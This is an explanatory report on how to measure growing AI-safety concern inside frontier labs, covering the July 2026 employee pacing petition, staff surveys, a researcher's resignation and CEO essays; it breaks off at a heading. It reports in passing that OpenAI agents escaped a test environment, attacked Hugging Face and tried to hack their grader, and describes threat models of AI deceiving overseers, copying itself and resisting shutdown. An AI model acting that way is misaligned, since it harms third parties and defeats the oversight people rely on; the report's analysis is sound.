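# Is concern about AI safety growing inside frontier labs, and how can the change be measured?

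## What it means for safety concern to gain ground in a lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and some of their leaders and employees think the technology could kill a large part of humanity. These companies make most of the decisions about how fast AI advances and how much testing comes first, so it matters whether that worry is spreading inside them and whether it changes what they do.

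Safety concern here means worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, above all by escaping human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes several ways this could happen. People could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure. A sufficiently autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. Or AI could start improving AI faster than anyone can follow, until its makers can no longer control the result. Much safety research is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A system that pursues other goals is called misaligned.

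People worry about AI for different reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers from AI safety with 1,775 from AI ethics. They found that ethics researchers have long worked on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. About 95% of the papers hardly engaged with the tensions between the two fields. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic has had its priorities wrong since its first safety policy, with too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the errors and misuse of today's chatbots. Whichever concern deserves priority, the two should be counted separately, because a lab could hire fifty people to make its chatbot less biased without becoming more concerned about catastrophe.

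### From belief to outcome

Concern can gain ground at several points in a lab, and it is easy to see a change at one and assume it at the others. People come to believe that the risk is serious. They say so, to colleagues or in public. The lab commits staff, money and compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models). It then behaves differently, for instance by delaying a release or letting outsiders inspect its work. If it has done the right things, the risk falls.

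Each link makes the next more likely but does not guarantee it. An employee may be concerned about safety but keep quiet. A chief executive may give warnings because they are useful in lobbying. A well-funded safety team may find a problem but lose the argument about what to do. A lab that holds back may achieve little if a competitor carries on. The last link is also the hardest to observe, because nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen.

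The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies, starting in 2023, show how public statements can fail to lead to action. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024, so public support was growing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept them. The average score was 53%. On securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

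The zeros are hard to interpret because the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reason to say little about security. Several zeros also went to firms that hardly build models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all scored at least 60% overall, though Meta scored zero on weight security. The White House had created no way to check, so outsiders could not tell a company that did the work quietly from one that did nothing.

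The newest promises are somewhat easier to check. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes another set of voluntary commitments, which six companies signed in September 2026. In December they added deadlines for setting up an internal safety team and hiring an external auditor by the end of the year, and for minimum standards for technical controls a month later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for an external auditor by signing a contract with one.

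### Four distinctions

A lab might have 10 safety researchers in a research staff of 100 and, two years later, 30 in a staff of 600. Its safety staff would have tripled, but their share of the research staff would have fallen from 10% to 5%. If making AI safe is a more or less fixed list of problems, the total matters more, because thirty people will get through the list faster than ten, however many colleagues they have. If every more capable model brings new problems, the share matters more, because safety work has to keep pace with capability research (the work of making models more powerful). Nobody knows which is right, so both numbers are worth tracking. Anyone reporting the share should also specify whether it is a share of papers, staff or compute, because these can differ within the same lab.

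There is also no settled definition of the safety work that goes into the numerator. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) says there is no consensus, in practice, on what makes a research topic AI safety. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the word "safety" has expanded to cover both less severe harms and new kinds of harm. A count of safety work can therefore rise because the word covers more than it used to.

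A different problem is that a lab can say it cares about safety without giving anything up. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts such cheap talk with costly signals, which are pledges or actions where the sender loses something if it backs down. It distinguishes four mechanisms. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building infrastructure for testing. It can accept installment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification. Or it can take on reducible costs, paying up front for something like a more interpretable model and earning the money back over time. These signals help in judging a lab's priorities because sending them means giving up money, time or advantage, which a lab that did not care about safety would have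 little reason to do.

It can be hard to work out what a safety decision costs a lab. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to the general public. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* attributes the decision to the model's skill at cyberattack, and notes that selected technology partners got access so that defenders could prepare. On its face the decision is a costly signal, since Anthropic gave up sales. Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) carried the opposite view from a technology insider, who called the company's warnings a hype machine for cornering the market. If he is even partly right, publicity made up for some of the lost sales. The decision is still better evidence of concern than a warning alone would have been, but probably weaker evidence than the lost sales suggest. The cost also depends on how far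 a lab goes. By August 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing or staging some releases, and OpenAI had paused some work, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) added that neither was stopping.

Growing concern also doesn't mean that safety work is enough for the risk. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, a job that is itself a sign the company invests in the problem. In September 2026 he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said, as Axios reported, that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) under human control. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what the best systems can do and how well people can control them. A lab could double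 its safety work in a year like that and still end the year with a wider gap. Whether more concern reduces the risk at all is a separate question.

Finally, the people who make decisions in a lab may not share the average view of its staff. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and researchers feared that those executives would choose profit over safety. If a few people set release dates, widespread concern among their colleagues may not delay a release. Leaders' public statements can also change independently of the rest of the lab. *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), a comparison of labs by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, contrasts two statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us", and in 2025 of a future that would feel "impressive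 but manageable". In 2025 OpenAI itself still called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic. The heads of Google DeepMind regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while Sundar Pichai, chief executive of its parent company, has said that the biggest risk could be missing out.

Safety concern can also gain ground when a lab's decision-makers change. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust. His appointment could matter more than several hundred staff signatures, depending on how often the board overrules management.

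### When labs know the measure

Labs read what outsiders write about them, and this affects the evidence. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a version of this problem in 1975. Central banks had targeted certain monetary measures because they tracked inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) quotes the popular wording, from Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A number is informative as long as it rises and falls with what it is meant to measure. Once a company gains from a high number, it will look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not improve what the number was meant to measure.

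Scores for safety frameworks measure what a lab writes and may not reflect what it does. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI 75% for a strong "speak-up culture" because its framework promises that employees can report noncompliance anonymously and without retaliation. It gives the company 50% for its culture around risk, largely because xAI mentioned surveying its employees. Any lab could earn the same scores by writing similar passages, even if it then retaliated against an employee who complained. The written promise still has some value, because that employee could point to it.

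Safetywashing, a term modeled on "greenwashing", means presenting other work as safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how easily this can happen in research. They collected a few dozen language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the dimension along which the models differed most. That dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their rankings on various safety tests.

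MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used as a measure of alignment, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench tracked capability at least as well as a typical capability test does. A lab could have trained a bigger model, watched the score go up and announced progress on safety, and its researchers might well have believed it. The figures come from models of 2024 and do not cover every safety test. Higher MT-Bench scores may still have come with some improvement in safety, but the score alone could not show whether they did.

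### The starting point

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of three leading labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. The organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion. Signing committed nobody to anything, but it meant that the heads of three leading labs had already expressed concern in about the strongest terms possible by the spring of 2023. Later warnings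 from the same three men therefore cannot show much growth. Evidence of any growth since then has to come from lower-ranking staff, or from what the labs spend and do.

### What to ask of each piece of evidence

Fortune (2026) cites Hubinger's figure alongside a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. The two figures do not show a trend, because the survey covered a whole research field and Hubinger is one man who works on the danger full time.

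More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a petition in July 2026 asking for tools to slow down automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. To judge how widespread this concern is, we also need to know how many employees could have signed. The signers would be about a quarter of 5,000 employees, but only about 3% of 50,000.

Signs of safety concern also differ in how much the lab stands to lose. An anonymous remark to a reporter causes the company some embarrassment at most, while postponing a model can lose it revenue and perhaps its lead.

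Whether concern has grown also depends on the starting date. Early in 2026 Axios wrote that most people at these companies remained bullish about steering the technology without damage to society. By November Mills was reporting that many at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Opinion may have changed within the year, but these are two journalists' impressions, the later one based on sources willing to talk, and nobody put the same question to the same people twice. In the autumn of 2026 Altman was praising a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. That is a sharp rise in concern from his optimism of 2025, but it looks more like a return to his position in May 2023.

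## The July 2026 petition by lab employees

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026), asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing. Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of frontier AI development, usually by agreement among labs or states. The employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They argued that society may need more time, but that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole field.

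A week before the petition, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) names two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as supporters of the initiative.

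The signatures measure support for being able to slow down, which is much weaker than support for slowing down. The signers did not ask any lab to slow down now, and they did not specify what the tools would be, who would use them, or what evidence would justify using them. Some headlines went further than the petition. ABC7, for example, ran a CNN story under the title *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers. He said they want the option of a pause but not a pause itself (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

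### Who signed

The petition had 1,134 signatories on launch day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later reported more than 1,290, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 1,324 on 2 August. About 86% of those 1,324 people had therefore signed by the day the petition went public. Many of these early signatories had presumably heard about it privately, from the organisers or colleagues, and the total depends a good deal on whom the organisers managed to reach.

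The signatories included some very senior people. Dario Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google, also signed. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, was on the list by early August. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

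A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list of signatures as *Pacing the Frontier* on launch day. Of its 1,134 entries, 533 (47%) came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic had the most signatures even though it is much smaller than Google or Meta.

### The signing rates

That evening Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, worked out signing rates for three companies. He searched the petition's web page for each company's name and divided the count by the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for it. Mowshowitz reproduced the figures:

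| Company | Signing rate | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

LinkedIn totals are rough. They can include former employees who never updated their profiles and contractors who name the lab as their employer, and they omit staff without profiles. If a fifth of the 5,567 people listed at Anthropic no longer worked there, its true rate would be 12.3%. The ranking is much more reliable than the percentages. OpenAI's rate would match Anthropic's only if OpenAI employed about 3,570 people, roughly a third of its LinkedIn total, and that total is unlikely to be so far off.

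The DeepMind figure has a worse problem, because it may count signers from outside the lab. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so 10,219 can only be the headcount of DeepMind, its AI lab. But most of the 199 signers gave their employer only as Google, and akrolsmir's copy includes a security chief from Google Cloud and many software engineers who named no division. If a quarter of the 199 worked outside DeepMind, the lab's rate would fall to about 1.5%.

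The signing rate also depends on which employees are counted in the denominator. Trask used whole workforces, which is consistent with a list that includes account executives and recruiters as well as scientists. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on the higher ranks, and that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed. If, hypothetically, Anthropic had 2,000 researchers and 400 of them had signed, the rate for researchers would be 20%, twice the rate for the company. The rate for senior researchers may be more useful for predicting what a lab will do, but nobody can calculate it from LinkedIn totals.

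### What a signature tells us

The count includes only people who chose to sign. Those who did not sign include people who disagreed, people who agreed but disliked the wording, people who worried about their jobs, and people who never saw the petition. Anthropic's 9.8% is therefore compatible with support for the request from almost everyone there, or from hardly anyone beyond those who signed. The count shows only that at least 546 people at Anthropic, give or take a few miscounted entries, were willing to go on record for it.

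However, the total is a minimum for how many employees support the request, not for how many are concerned about safety. It counts every signer equally, but the comments they left, which akrolsmir also copied, show that their views differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted coordination to slow it. David Clyde, who works on the first stage of training OpenAI's models, was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would at least be better than an improvised one. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote about labor markets, democratic institutions and the environment as well as safety, and wanted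 binding regulation.

A signature is also weaker evidence of concern if signing carried little personal risk, as was the case for many people. Anthropic announced that it supported the petition and pointed out that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI endorsed the goal too, and Sam Altman said, according to Axios, that the company had helped shape the language. On a team whose managers had all signed, it may have been more awkward to refuse than to sign. However, most signatures probably came before the public endorsements, so some early signers may not have known how safe they were. Of the 1,134 entries on launch day, 267 were anonymous and listed only the signer's company. At least some of those people presumably saw a risk in being named.

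Employees at Meta had some support from their chief scientist but not from their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On the day of the petition, he attacked rival labs for discourse he called "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported. A Meta signature is therefore probably better evidence of personal conviction than one from Anthropic, although only 62 Meta employees signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the petition, but Anthropic's signing rate was about three times OpenAI's, so endorsement does not explain the whole pattern. Anthropic may attract people who are already worried, or the organisers may have had more friends there. The LinkedIn figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

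The petition was addressed to a government and required nothing of any lab, so companies could endorse it without changing what they did. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies whose leaders had signed, "They could just stop." The signers argue in the petition that a lab that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and may not slow the field by much. That argument is reasonable, but it also lets a company support pacing without slowing down for as long as governments do nothing. Other critics suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. OpenAI had also signed an open letter of 24 July defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison read that letter as an attempt to prevent governments from restricting such models in the name of safety. A company can hold both positions without contradiction, but its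 two signatures are little evidence of which it would put first if they conflicted.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Lab employees had spoken out together before, in June 2024, when thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They asked the labs to end agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

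The number of signers rose from 13 in 2024 to 1,324 in 2026, but concern may not have risen a hundredfold. The 2024 signers accused their current or former employers and asked them to give up some power over their staff, while the 2026 signers asked a government for something that two of the main employers also wanted. An employee who was equally worried in both years could reasonably have signed only the second time. The labs had also hired many people in between, and the 2024 signers included former staff, who have less to fear from a manager.

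The change in anonymity fits this reading. In 2024, six of 13 signers (46%) withheld their names, compared with 24% on launch day in 2026. This is weak evidence because the first group was so small, but it suggests that speaking up had become easier. Concern may well have grown too. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have had to circulate the same text on the same terms in both years.

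### Was the wording too soft?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for many years that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, went through the petition clause by clause. He called it progress and praised the sentence on automated AI research, but said the rest understates the danger. The signers open by saying that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares considered this a very mild description of a field whose experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

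He also objected to the reasons given for buying time. "Emerging risks" can mean future AI replacing humanity, which he thought many signers had in mind, but most readers will probably think of today's models breaking out of their test environments. "Security measures" and stronger oversight sound reassuring, but he thought they would be useless once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He thought people in a mature field of engineering would call a response like the petition's "laughably negligent". He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

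Mowshowitz agreed with much of this. He also found the opening sentence weak and preferred Soares's version of the central clause. But he defended the petition's wording as a whole, including the phrase about emerging risks, which he called "maximally ambiguous on purpose". He argued that many signers would not have signed a text that said "stop". People who think a slowdown is premature could sign one that said "pace", and because the petition didn't mention extinction, they could sign without taking a view on how bad things could get. He thought security and oversight would not be enough, but that people who accept that they are necessary can discuss later whether they are sufficient.

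The comments partly support him. Hadfield and Sawyer would probably have balked at a call to stop, and another OpenAI signer, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that he was not in favor of stopping. Micah Carroll of OpenAI would have gone further than the petition, since he thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nobody circulated the stronger version, so any estimate of how many signatures it would have lost is a guess.

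The soft wording attracted many signatures, which is useful in Washington, but it made each one less informative as a measure of concern. We might have learned more about fear of catastrophe inside the labs from 200 signatures under Soares's sentence than from 1,324 under the one the organisers chose.

### What a staff survey would add

Petition organisers want as many supporters as possible, but measuring how common a belief is also requires hearing from people who don't hold it. A good staff survey would start from a complete list of employees, invite all of them or a random sample, and report how many answered. It would ask about the risk directly, offer a range of answers, and repeat the questions later with the same wording.

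Anthropic surveyed its staff less than two weeks after the petition. *The AI expectations gap* (2026), by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, compares what its employees and the American public expect from AI. 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. Park Jung-hwan's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic polled its staff on 9–12 August and received 1,334 answers from across all departments, which it did not weight. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the population.

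The questions were worded more precisely than anything in the petition. Respondents saw eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The two polls handled uncertainty differently, which complicates the comparison. Depending on the question, 12–21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know", so some who were unsure may have picked a date.

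The 1,334 answers would be a response rate of about 24%, based on the LinkedIn total from late July. If every employee who did not answer disagreed with the majority, the true share expecting a Nobel-level discovery would be about 22%, not 91%. A gap that large is implausible, because the poll was open to people of any opinion, whereas a petition seeks only people who agree with it. Still, employees who are excited about AI may have been more likely to answer.

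Surveys also let researchers compare answers to different questions. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that this link is similar among staff and the public. A petition with one request and one possible answer doesn't allow such comparisons. Repeating survey questions can also show how views change. When Morning Consult surveyed the public again in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, as Park notes.

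The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how quickly firms will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether displaced workers will find new jobs, so the answers don't measure concern about safety. An employee who expects Nobel-level AI by 2030 might welcome it or fear it. The answers do suggest that the Anthropic staff who responded are close to a consensus on the petition's premise that progress will be very rapid.

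AI Impacts, a research project, runs the best-known series of surveys that ask directly about catastrophe. It surveys authors at the main machine learning conferences, and received 352 answers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, with response rates of about 21%, 17% and 15%. Each survey asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three years. On this measure, the typical researcher was no more worried in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, than in 2016. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences than the earlier two, so the populations differ, and most of these authors did not work at frontier labs.

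In the 2022 survey, the figure doubled from 5% to 10% when the question named loss of control as the cause, which shows how much wording matters. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should not be higher. Different groups of respondents answered the two questions, and naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. A lab that changed its wording between two surveys could double its apparent concern even if nobody changed their mind.

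A lab could ask all its staff the 2016 question once a year, let them answer anonymously, and publish the share of employees on its payroll who responded. Breaking the answers down by seniority and team would show whether the people who decide on releases are as worried as everyone else. Anthropic collected 1,334 answers in four days, so adding one more question would take it very little extra work.

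## A resignation, the chief executives' warnings and public attention

Six weeks after the petition, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned in a long post on X. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He almost certainly posted it on Tuesday, 8 September. Fortune (2026) gives that date, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also says Tuesday, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says Monday.

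ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) describes Coxon as a former safety researcher, but he worked on pretraining, which is capability research. Safety teams recruit people who already worry about catastrophe, so a worried pretraining researcher is better evidence than a worried safety researcher that concern has spread beyond those teams, though Coxon is only one person.

"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. If he is right about Anthropic, nearly everyone there can be concerned without the company slowing down, because their concern gives them a reason to try to win the race.

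The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, not fake. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". His post is therefore useful testimony about what people in the labs believe, but he did not report misconduct at Anthropic.

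### The replies from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was "correct". In the same post, he put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Their claims differ slightly. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which was about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. Coxon's "could" is also less specific than Hubinger's estimate, since it is compatible with a chance of 1% or 50%.

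Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." In November, however, several of Mills's sources described executives who had lost touch with the severity of the risks. Both accounts could still be true if senior researchers are very worried and the people who run the business are less so.

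Researchers had left labs with similar warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts this as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. In September, unlike before, three people who still worked at the company publicly agreed with the person leaving. But all three do safety work at the lab best known for safety, so their agreement is little evidence of what the typical employee there thinks, and no evidence of what employees at OpenAI or Google think.

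### What Amodei and Altman called for

By 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that labs must slow down how quickly they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was his alarm at the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

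Neither reason is Coxon's resignation. Amodei's essay came out four days after Coxon's post, and news coverage linked the two, but Amodei may well have started writing before the post.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.
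2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei wanted government help with this, including an antitrust waiver, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking the law.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei thought a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat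 fast", and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

The essay shows a change in what Amodei wants done, but not necessarily in how worried he is. He had signed the extinction statement in May 2023. He writes that slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are good enough to study, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That improvement in the models could have changed his mind about pacing even if his estimate of the danger had stayed the same since 2023.

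Sam Altman endorsed the call the same Saturday and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He went further in a post on the night of 13 September, writing that he would welcome federal safety rules but did not think OpenAI needed to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. The same article reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. Its older policies dealt mainly with the release of finished models.

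Neither man proposed to stop. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outsiders confirming it, rather than halting training. He was firmer in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The sequel proposes legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then Anthropic had started working with its own embedded evaluators, so it had begun to act on the first step within about two months.

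The White House was not persuaded. President Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Vice President Vance said there were obvious risks, but that so many AI companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

### Counting views, searches and news stories

Lichtenberg compares how many people saw three of the resignation posts:

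| Who resigned | From | When | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

Coxon's count had reached 115 million views by the evening of 9 September and 150 million soon afterwards. X can count more than one view from the same person. The counts also cover different periods, but no choice of period would close a gap this large.

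The three posts made similar arguments, so something else must explain the difference. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become hostile to AI for other reasons, mainly data centers. Several pollsters found that opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026. That may be part of the explanation, but Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and got a sixth as many views as Leike did when hardly anyone objected to data centers. Endorsements from current employees and the summer's hacking incidents probably also helped Coxon.

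Luck may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible as they hear it more often, and hear it more often because others find it plausible. A cascade can start from something as arbitrary as which accounts share a post first, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. A hundredfold difference in views therefore does not mean that Coxon was more credible than Sharma, or that the public was a hundred times more interested.

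Search data are better for following attention over time. Google Trends shows a term's share of all searches in a region, scaled so that the highest point in the chosen period is 100. It goes back to 2004, so anyone can compare September 2026 with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It does not show how many people searched, or why. The results also depend heavily on the term chosen. *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) shows that by 13 October US searches for "super intelligence" had tripled, while interest in "AI" was falling. But Trump had just adopted "super intelligence" as his name for AI, so many people were probably looking up the new phrase. People who search for "AI" may want a chatbot, a share price or help with homework. A narrower phrase such as "AI extinction" would be a better guide to safety concern, though the series would be noisier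 because fewer people search for it.

To count news coverage, a researcher picks a fixed set of outlets and search terms, counts the matching stories each week, and divides by the total number of stories those outlets published. Without a fixed set, syndication inflates the count. The Associated Press story about Amodei and Altman, for example, also ran on the ABC News website. A count also gives every story equal weight. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) and ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) would each add one to the September total, though in the ABC News story Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University says that existential risk gets media hype "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". News counts show when editors thought a subject mattered, but they are weak evidence of what readers concluded.

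### Being worried and thinking it matters

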